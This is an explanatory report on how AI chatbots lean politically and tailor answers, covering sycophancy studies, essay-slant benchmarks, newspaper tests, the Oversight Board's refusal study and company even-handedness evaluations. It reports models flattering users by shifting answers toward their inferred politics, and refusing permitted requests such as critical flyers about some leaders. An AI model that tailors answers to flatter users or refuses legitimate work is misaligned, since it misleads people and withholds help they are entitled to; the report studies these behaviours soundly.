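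Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* that a model that starts left of centre is further from a right-wing position, so it can move further right than left without being more sycophantic towards right-wing users. The Brazilian results mostly fit this explanation. Nearly all the models started on the left and moved further for a right-wing user, while Grok 4.1 Fast, the only one that started on the right, moved further for a left-wing user. But Gemini 2.5 Flash started on the left and moved further left than right.

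### Identity and opinion

A user can reveal their politics by saying who they are or by saying what they think. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the two separately on 13 models. They wrote 450 short, neutral news items about policy, each with evidence for both the left and the right, and asked the models to comment. Some prompts described the user as one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, such as "Committed Conservatives". Others added a first-person argument for one side that gave no clue to the user's identity, and some added both. Three language models scored each response from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

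All 13 models moved towards the politics they associated with the user's identity, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The models that reacted most to users' identities tended to react least to their opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). The table shows the gap between each model's responses to right-wing and left-wing users.

| Model | Gap from identity alone | Gap from opinion alone |
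|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative figure means it leaned against the user's argument. A test using only stated opinions would have rated it resistant to sycophancy, though it was among the models most affected by the user's identity.

When a prompt contained both signals, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the separate shifts and close to the larger of the two. When the signals conflicted because a user described as a Committed Conservative argued for a left-wing position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved about seven points to the right, following the stereotype rather than what the user had written.

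Tailoring to identity was also less visible than tailoring to a stated opinion. The graders judged that 9% of baseline responses left out one side's facts or arguments, compared with 28% when the user stated an opinion and 20% when the prompt gave an identity. A user who has expressed no opinion may therefore get a tailored answer that looks balanced.

The exact scores call for some caution. On a sample of 100 responses to prompts with both signals, the graders' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63). The identity descriptions were explicitly political, and the prompt told the model it was writing for that user, which encourages some tailoring. Someone who mentions only their age or job would probably see a much smaller effect, judging by the biographies that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested.

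### How far a model can be moved

In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) measured how far context can change a model's political answers. They asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom and compared the answers after left-wing and right-wing prompts. System prompts that told the model to take a side, or listed positions on nine issues, had little effect on most models. Putting a few example questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user's message had a much larger effect, and more examples produced larger shifts. Answers from GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shifted most consistently, while those from Llama 3.3 70B barely changed in English.

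Bianchi and colleagues then reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the less liberal answer. Most of the models in that test moved opposite to the expected direction. Only the two GPT-5 models and the small Gemma 2 2B behaved as before. Some of the other models' apparent political movement was therefore probably a reaction to the form of the questions.

Bućan and colleagues found that system prompts had a very large effect. They gave seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4.3, a paragraph describing one of 12 political personas to adopt. The persona explained about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. Newer models and much fuller instructions probably explain most of the difference from Bianchi and colleagues' result. The percentages are high partly because the personas covered the whole political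 spectrum, and playing a role on request is not sycophancy. But the result shows that these models can answer from almost any political position, so a user may see strongly slanted answers even from a model with a weak default lean.

Ordinary conversation can also change a model's answers. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 34.2% of 38 topics when the user asked for its view directly, and on 94.7% when the user argued a position.

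A model's answers can change with the asker's vocabulary alone. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the same policy questions in each political side's preferred terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". In multiple-choice tests, switching terms reversed the side GPT-6 Luna supported in 20.9% of pairs, but in no more than 0.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Loaded terms can carry assumptions, so some reversals may have occurred because the new terms slightly changed the question.

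### Chatbots that remember their users

A chatbot with memory can carry these cues from one conversation to the next. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up ChatGPT accounts with opposing views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. Repeating a statement up to ten times did not get it into ChatGPT's memory, but discussing the reasons behind it often did. They then opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. The account with Republican views got more answers that mentioned "economy" and "local", and the one with Democratic views got more that mentioned "democracy" and "global". The study was small, tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and relied largely on the researchers' own reading of the answers.

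Real conversations contain weaker clues about a user's politics. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini then explained policies on ten political topics with and without a student's chat history, and the students rated how well each explanation matched their views. The history alone made no significant difference, but when a model could infer the student's politics very accurately, the match improved by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's guess about their politics at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude's in 45%. The experiment used full chat histories, and commercial memory systems may select and use information differently.

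Training on user feedback could strengthen the effect. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), the small model Mistral-7B learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19–24% of test questions.

Two people can therefore get politically different answers from the same model, and each may assume theirs is the model's standard answer. Some tailoring is useful, such as when a user wants a policy explained in terms of their own priorities. It is harder to defend when the user wants to know what the other side thinks, or when one group gets fewer answers. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the prompts with biographies, and it more often failed to answer when the user was conservative. To check for tailoring, users can turn off ChatGPT's memory and ask again in a new chat,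 though a single comparison is weak evidence.

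## Slant in essays, arguments and other written answers

Tests of slant examine what chatbots write in response to the requests people usually make, such as to write an essay, explain a dispute or suggest arguments. They mostly find the same left lean on American issues as the questionnaires do, but its size depends heavily on the task. In mid-2026 one test found that 80% of a GPT model's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while another found that a GPT model usually wrote balanced texts.

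### From a request to a score

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built a test from requests that people had sent to language models. They took 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of conversations, removed those unrelated to politics, and grouped most of the rest by subject, which gave them 212 issues. Four graduate students then turned about 8,700 requests for writing help into templates by replacing the issue with a blank and deleting any words that pushed the text in one direction. They kept everything else, including typing errors, so one template is "write me a poeem about" followed by the blank.

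Each issue comes in a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Combining these with 3,916 templates produces about 2.5 million prompts. Using many templates matters because genre, like wording, can tilt an answer. For example, speeches usually take a side, unlike most summaries.

The death penalty shows how a score comes about. Röttger and colleagues put each issue into 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt, so every model wrote 5,000 texts about the death penalty from the neutral version alone. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, then read each text and assigned it to one of five stances or marked it as a refusal. The shares in this table are invented:

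| Stance | What the text does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives only arguments for the death penalty | 4% |
| 2 | Argues for it but mentions an objection | 6% |
| 3 | Stays neutral or balances the two sides | 30% |
| 4 | Argues against it but mentions a point in its favour | 35% |
| 5 | Gives only arguments against it | 25% |

The score is the share of texts in favour minus the share against, here 10% minus 60%, or −0.50. The real models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. Röttger and colleagues compared these scores with votes on iSideWith, a website where visitors answer yes or no to political questions. Democratic voters there were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, so the models were more opposed to it than the Democrats were.

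The researchers could match 20 of their issues to questions on the website. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of these, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The voters were volunteers, not a representative sample. They had to answer yes or no, so a score of zero means they split evenly, whereas a model gets zero if it writes only balanced texts. Democrats were split fairly evenly on the death penalty, so a perfectly balanced model would have counted as close to them on that issue.

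The classifier was good enough for this purpose. When tested on 500 texts that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, it often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never confused one side's arguments with the other's.

The eight models in the study date from 2024, so their scores may not apply to newer models. On 180 of the 212 issues, GPT-4o mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts, and on 111 of those 180 the stance was for or against rather than neutral. Most people would want some of this consistency, such as the model's opposition to domestic violence. But it also wrote almost uniformly in favour of gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided, while its texts on abortion were nearly always balanced.

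Röttger and colleagues also tested whether a model would write for the side a user chose. GPT-4o mini usually complied on 167 issues when asked for a positive text and on 197 when asked for a negative one. Purely negative texts were harder to get on issues that the model praised by default. A user who disagrees with a model's default position may therefore get a weaker essay, with more of the other side's points, than a user who agrees.

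### What American readers see

Classifiers can identify which side a text takes, but not whether readers would find it slanted. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied readers' perceptions in 2025. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans. The respondents made 180,126 judgments, or about 18 each. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, they compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them.

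*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw it in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven. The perceived slant was strongest for OpenAI's models, at about four times that of Google's, which was the weakest.

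The death penalty was among the questions here too. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish it, because doing so "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw it as left-leaning. A Google model's answer included strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

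*AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) describes a second round of ratings, covering the main models available in late summer 2025. Readers rated all of them except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok as the furthest left. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. The Grok result is surprising because xAI had already changed Grok's instructions in July and moved its survey answers to the right. A model's choices between fixed options evidently don't determine how readers judge its prose.

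Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. Readers found the resulting answers less slanted and better, and said they were more likely to use a model that wrote this way. The reduction in perceived slant was particularly clear among Republicans. The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance" and "complex", and phrases such as "careful consideration". It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better arguments for the other side and how much from the cautious tone. Comparing readers' reactions to two answers with identical arguments, only one of them in a cautious tone, would separate these effects.

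### The text or the reader

Perceived slant depends on both the text and the reader. Democrats and Republicans rated the same answers differently, so the ratings depend partly on who is reading. But Democrats also called answers left-leaning when those answers mostly agreed with their own views, which they would have had no reason to do if slant depended only on the reader. Their ratings are the study's best evidence that the texts themselves are slanted.

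The head-to-head design also removes part of the effect of a reader's own bias. Someone who sees everything as a little too left-wing will probably judge both answers in a pair that way, so comparing them is still informative. This makes the ranking of the models more reliable than the estimates of how far each one is from neutral, which depend on who the readers are.

Readers can also misjudge slant. People who believe something false may see an accurate answer as slanted. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reduced this problem by choosing questions that mostly depend on values. Hall accepts that answers users find neutral may not be factually correct, and planned to test questions with clearer facts. It is harder to detect when readers miss a real slant. Democrats and Republicans may both call an answer fair if it leaves out an argument that neither group knows.

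Even so, replacing the human readers with a model would be a mistake. Hall reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of real Americans. This matters more for the companies' own tests, which rely on such ratings (see the next section), than for IssueBench, whose classifier only has to identify which side a text argues for.

### The Washington Post's thirty-word answers

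In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions designed by researchers, with personalisation turned off and answers limited to about 30 words. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, the same number that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The table combines the percentages from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* with the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

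| Model | Only left | Only right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. It and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades. Arya also leaned left, although Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises it as built on conservative principles.

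Grok's answers were one-sided 73% of the time, almost as often as DeepSeek's, but the side varied by question. On trans rights, for instance, Grok gave only the right-leaning position. Mediaite counts Grok among the most balanced models, yet someone who asked it about one issue would usually have read only one side's case, whereas Gemini nearly always gave both.

Differences of a few points in the table mean little. With 30 questions, Claude's 43% and Grok's 40% are one answer apart. If the questions are treated as a random sample of political issues, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's 80% is roughly 63% to 90%, which is still far from Gemini's score.

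A more basic problem with the scoring is that giving both sides isn't always the better answer. On whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. The scoring rewards this just as it rewards a balanced answer on taxes. The Decoder also points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

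The 30-word limit may have made answers one-sided, because 30 words are barely enough for one argument. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of the test in which the Post's instructions gave results similar to the original. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the word limit, and to 34% when the writer also removed the rest of the system prompt, which included an instruction to write at a ninth-grade level.

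This is one person's rerun, but the drop is too large to ignore. The 80% figure seems to reflect how the model shortens an answer more than how it usually discusses politics. The result still matters because people do ask for short answers, and when the model had room for only one side, it nearly always gave the left's.

### Writing for a Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted IssueBench to the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. The study, led from Chalmers University of Technology, combined 107 policy proposals with 77 IssueBench templates translated into Swedish, which ranged from policy briefs to social media captions. Of the proposals, 97 came from online questionnaires that match Swedish voters with parties. Between 30 July and 12 August, the researchers gave six models each combination of proposal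 and template in a neutral, a positive and a negative version. Of the 148,302 requests, 146,350 produced a usable text.

Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the texts by stance. Each text then counted from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against), and a model's position on a proposal was the average of its neutral-version texts, leaving out refusals. When the proposal was that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote:

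| Texts | Stance | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Only for | +2 | +22 |
| 1 | Mostly for | +1 | +1 |
| 25 | Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | Mostly against | −1 | −17 |
| 20 | Only against | −2 | −40 |

Grok's total of −34 across 74 texts gives an average of −0.46, while the other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also differed on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants (+1.22 against an average of −0.03), and its texts were more supportive of deporting people for minor offences and of prison sentences for children. On trans rights, at least, the Swedish result agrees with the Washington Post's, and both tests used Grok 4.3.

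GPT was the most neutral model. At least half of its texts were balanced or descriptive on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with 43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 9 for Grok. Most of Grok's texts gave only arguments in favour on 50 proposals, and most of DeepSeek's did so on 38. No model wrote mainly against any proposal.

That last result probably reflects the prompts more than politics. IssueBench fills the blank in its prompts with a topic, while the Swedish version fills it with a proposal. In the researchers' example, the "neutral" request is for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which most writers would take as a request to argue in favour. On average, the models apart from Grok supported both a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these positions point in opposite political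 directions. GPT's balanced texts are more notable because the request seemed to invite one-sided ones.

Bruinsma and colleagues compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties by coding each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2 and measuring its distance from the model's position. On a third legal gender, for example, the Social Democrats were coded −2, and Grok's position was 1.54 away. Averaged over 97 proposals, the Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, with average distances of 1.45 to 1.52. But the conservative Moderates were practically as close to Grok, and after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

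Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarises this as a lack of party preference, with Grok as the exception. That finding is well supported, but "middle-ground" can be misread. A model that argued for a wealth tax in one text and for lower income taxes in the next would end up in the middle without writing anything balanced. A model that scored zero on every proposal would be at least 1 point from every party on each one, and closest to the party with the mildest coded positions. Ending up near the Social Democrats is therefore weak evidence that a model agrees with them.

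Two people were due to check the classifier by independently classifying 540 of the study's texts, but they had not finished when the paper appeared, so the classifier's errors in Swedish are unknown. Those errors would have to be very large, and specific to one model, to create the gap between GPT and Grok.

### Why the two tests disagree about GPT

The length of the answers probably explains most of the disagreement. The Post's models had 30 words, while the Swedish texts could run to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, which leaves room for counter-arguments. The LessWrong rerun supports this because GPT's share of purely left-leaning answers more than halved when the format became less restrictive, while the country and the questions stayed the same.

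Differences in scoring don't seem to explain why the Swedish results look more balanced than the Post's. The Post counted an answer as "both" if it contained a position from each side. The Swedish study had a separate class for texts that mostly argue for one side but mention the other. Many of those texts would have counted as "both" under the Post's more generous rule, which would make the Swedish results look even more balanced.

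The country matters mainly because the political centre differs from one country to another. Sweden has higher taxes and a larger welfare state than the United States, which could help explain why most models came out close to the middle of the Swedish parties. That difference doesn't explain why GPT wrote so many neutral texts, since a text that gives equal weight to both sides is neutral in either country. The topics may be part of the reason, because American disputes over abortion or guns are familiar worldwide, and a model may have learned a firmer position on them than on Swedish fuel rules.

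The models also differed. The Post tested GPT-5.5, while the Swedish team tested "GPT Chat Latest" as it stood on 5 May 2026. OpenAI can attach that label to new versions, and the two models may have had different post-training. Both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 under those same names, and both models wrote many one-sided texts in each test. The contradiction is therefore largely confined to GPT, which seems to leave out the other side's arguments only when it has to be brief.

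Asking GPT for a longer answer, or explicitly for both sides, is likely to reduce the slant. In the Swedish study, all six models also followed instructions to argue against a proposal in 97–99% of texts and instructions to argue for one in 83–93%.

### Criticising leaders

A model can also favour one side by refusing to write. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models would criticise governments and leaders. In March 2026 the Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, sent 10 models seven kinds of request. The requests covered 10 countries and territories, with four targets in each and five repetitions. Two of the seven kinds of request were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick).

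The Board grouped the places by their laws into those that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and those that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Three of the five permissive places are in Asia or South America, so the study does not compare Western leaders with authoritarian ones.

On average, the models refused 34% of the requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16%, Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. Claude refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it wrote that it could not create a flyer criticising Xi "or any other political leader", but it wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump.

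The figures for some other models are less certain. A table about Taiwan appears to swap the refusal rates given in the report's text for the Google and DeepSeek models, and also for OpenAI's two models. The overall average of 14% is the same either way.

The Board suggests that models are extending repressive laws to users in other countries. It sent its requests from an internet address in Australia, where none of those laws apply, and Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the king when it refused. But the Board also notes that a model's stated reason is poor evidence of the real cause. Caution about the user's safety could produce much of the same pattern, because the flyer request said that a protest was taking place in the country concerned, and handing out such a flyer in Bangkok could get someone arrested. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this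 explanation.

Taiwan fits neither explanation well. It has strong protections for free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. The model may treat anything related to the dispute between China and Taiwan as sensitive.

The refusals don't mean that the models favor repressive governments. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, models refused equally often (41%) for permissive and restrictive governments. The models that answered more often recommended supporting the permissive ones, and Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive one. They also advised against joining a protest more often in restrictive countries, mostly because of the danger. A government can thus benefit from a model whose answers are unfavorable to it, if the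 model won't help its critics.

One weakness of the design is that the targets have done different things, so some differences between the texts may be justified. *Poli-Bias* avoids this problem by describing an invented violation of international law and swapping the two countries' names while keeping every other detail. Across 5,600 pairs of prompts, a language model scored from 0 to 15 how unevenly seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) treated the two countries. Even answers about fictional countries received some points, because two long answers always differ somewhat. All seven models scored higher when the countries were real rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine, than when they were fictional or on good terms. The gap ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.1 for Qwen3.5 122B. The unevenness showed mostly in loaded wording and in how the answers assigned responsibility.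 For some models, much of it came from refusing the task, or calling the scenario false, for only one of the two countries.

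## How AI companies test whether their models treat both sides alike

In the companies' own tests, the newest models treat opposing political sides almost equally well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, running without a system prompt, gave even-handed answers to 98.3% of matched pairs of requests, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October the company reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, found no pair count, grader or margin of error for that result.

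The companies mainly measure how well a model serves a user who has already chosen a side. This explains much of the apparent contradiction between these scores and the left lean that questionnaires find in most models.

The companies also have commercial reasons to publish good scores. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic released its test as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". A presidential order requires chatbots sold to the government to be free of political bias. But Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* points out that the order's definition of bias favours the government's own position on contested issues such as diversity programmes.

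### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic had reported on political bias in each new model since February 2025, using a manual test. In November 2025 it released an automated version with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories, evaluations of evidence and direct questions about what the model would support.

One of Anthropic's examples concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. In an invented pair of this kind, one prompt requests an essay arguing that the Democrats have the better healthcare plan, and the other requests the same essay for the Republicans. The model answers each prompt separately, without seeing the other. A model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the original test, then assesses the two essays in three ways:

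- For even-handedness, it compares their depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for the Democrats and a few bullet points for the Republicans would get a low score.
- For opposing perspectives, it checks whether the essays acknowledge the other side, for example in a sentence that begins with "however".
- For refusals, it checks whether the model declined to write either essay.

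Anthropic tested six models this way in November 2025.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The top four models are too close to rank. The three percentage points between them amount to about 40 of the 1,350 pairs, and the models ran under different conditions. The Claude models had a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, Grok and Llama had their own companies' system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that a system prompt can change the result appreciably, so GPT-5 might have scored higher with one, and Gemini's score is more impressive without one. Llama scored far below the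 rest, which the lack of a system prompt can't explain because Llama had one.

An even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that gave conservatives the weaker essay in every failed pair would get the same score as one that failed equally often but split its failures evenly between the two sides, though only the first would be systematically biased. Llama 4's score of 66% therefore shows that its answers were often unequal, but not which side they favoured.

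A high average can also hide failures concentrated in one topic. Anthropic gives every pair the same weight, however much the public cares about the topic. On a test of this size, a model can fail 13 pairs and still score 99%. If each topic has nine pairs, those failures could include every pair about abortion.

The second score is harder to interpret, because a user who requests a persuasive essay may not want the other side's objections in it. Opus 4.1's 46% is better than Llama 4's 31% if the aim is to inform readers, but not obviously better if the aim is to follow the user's request. The objections indicate bias only if they appear more often in one side's essays than in the other's.

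### When models refuse

Refusals have become rarer in Anthropic's tests. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of the political prompts, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% in June 2026, the lowest rate of the three models Anthropic compared at the time.

A model with a low refusal rate could still refuse one side more often than the other. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of the 2,700 prompts, or about 57, and if all of these came from one side, that side's refusal rate would be 4.2%. The even-handedness score makes this unlikely, because only about 23 pairs failed, and a pair should normally fail if the model helps one side and refuses the other. Most of the refusals must therefore have come from pairs in which the model refused both requests.

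Some refusals are appropriate, so Anthropic has a separate test with 300 election requests that break its rules and 300 that do not. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of the requests that broke the rules and refused none of the others. A model can also help with only part of a request. In one case Anthropic describes, Sonnet 5 wrote a voter-registration message but changed a line implying that it might already be too late to register, because the line could discourage people from voting.

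These low rates may not apply outside the United States. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the prompts in the paired test, which is mostly about American politics. It refused far more of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks criticizing the authorities, especially in places that punish such criticism. The comparison is rough because the requests differed in type as well as country.

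### Training a model to be even-handed

One way Anthropic works on even-handedness is through character training, a form of reinforcement learning in which it rewards answers that fit a written list of traits. It has published several of the traits it has used since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control without expressing a personal opinion.

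Some of the traits can conflict with other goals. One is to avoid producing rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", yet Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and the paired test includes persuasive essays. Under another trait, it isn't the model's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. This protects users from lectures, but it could also make a model less likely to tell someone that a political belief is false. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

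The second method is the system prompt, which is quicker to change but covers fewer users because it applies in Anthropic's own app. A business that builds a product on Claude writes its own instructions and can choose to give the product a political viewpoint, within Anthropic's usage rules. Anthropic encourages these developers to copy its wording on even-handedness but does not require it.

The scores without a system prompt suggest that Mythos 5.1's improvement came from the model and not from its instructions. Anthropic attributes the gain to requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. In the app, where the system prompt applied, Fable 5.1 (the same model with more safeguards) was about as even-handed as other recent Claude models.

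### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, scores answers individually instead of comparing them in pairs. It has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization". The charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

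A model grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes.

| Axis | What the grader penalises |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
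| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate view and leaving out others when the user did not request one side |
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

The grader scores each axis and then gives the answer an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). The rubric is so strict that even the answers OpenAI wrote as its own examples of objectivity score above zero.

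The older models GPT-4o and o3 had what OpenAI calls worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138. The company reports that the two GPT-5 versions reduced bias by about 30% compared with earlier models. If the reduction applies to those figures, GPT-5 would score between 0.07 and 0.10. The relative improvement is large, but both the old and new scores are low on a scale that OpenAI designed, and it is hard to tell how different the answers would look. When bias did appear, it was usually personal opinions, asymmetric coverage or escalation. The models rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user.

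In OpenAI's tests, models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. In every model family tested, charged liberal questions pulled the models further from neutral than charged conservative ones did. The liberal questions may simply have been more provocative, since no one can match two such questions exactly.

Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shifted further for conservative users, which appears to contradict OpenAI's finding. But they measured how far a model moved from its starting point, while OpenAI measured how far from neutral it ended up. A model that starts left of centre and moves equally far towards every user will end up further from neutral with a liberal than with a conservative. Both results are therefore to be expected from a sycophantic model with a left lean.

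### What "less than 0.01%" means

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. That could still be close to 100 answers in every million.

The total also includes answers about recipes, homework and computer code, which leave little room for political bias. The share of political answers that are biased would be more useful. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

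Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations and found that about 5.75% of US conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's answers were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 0.17% of the political ones, or about one in 575, which is still low. This estimate is rough because the two products have different users and the political share changes over time. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Claude's share reached about 10% on Election Day.

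The estimate also depends on the score above which OpenAI counts an answer as biased, which it does not disclose. Even its reference answers score above zero, so the cutoff must be somewhat higher than that. A slightly lower cutoff could multiply the number of answers counted as biased. The figure supports the conclusion that blatant bias is rare in ordinary use, but subtle slant, which readers notice only when they compare answers, could be much more common.

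### Models grading models

In both tests, a company used its own model to grade its own products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models, which counts against the most obvious worry, that Claude would favour Claude. Anthropic also had other models regrade some of the answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85%.

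Those percentages overstate how well the graders agree, because most pairs pass. Suppose two graders each passed 90% of the pairs at random. They would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. The models' 92% is a little more than halfway from that baseline to perfect agreement, and the human raters' 85% is only a sixth of the way. The true baseline depends on how many pairs each grader passed, and the humans may have seen a different mix of pairs. Even so, people seem to agree rather poorly on which pairs are even-handed, which makes it hard to check whether the models are right.

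The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. When Anthropic checked the disagreements by hand, it found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree, without doing what the user had asked. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which one side got the clearer and more persuasive case. Claude failed such pairs. Llama's 66% is therefore partly due to a strict grader, although the stricter grading seems closer to what even-handedness is supposed to mean.

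Two graders can also agree because they make the same mistake. Both were trained on similar text, and Hall has found that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of Americans. If both rate a progressive term as neutral, neither will mark an answer down for using it, and their agreement will make the score seem more reliable than it is. Anthropic trains Claude towards its own idea of even-handedness and then uses Claude to grade for it, so a flaw in that idea could affect both Claude's answers and the scores they receive.

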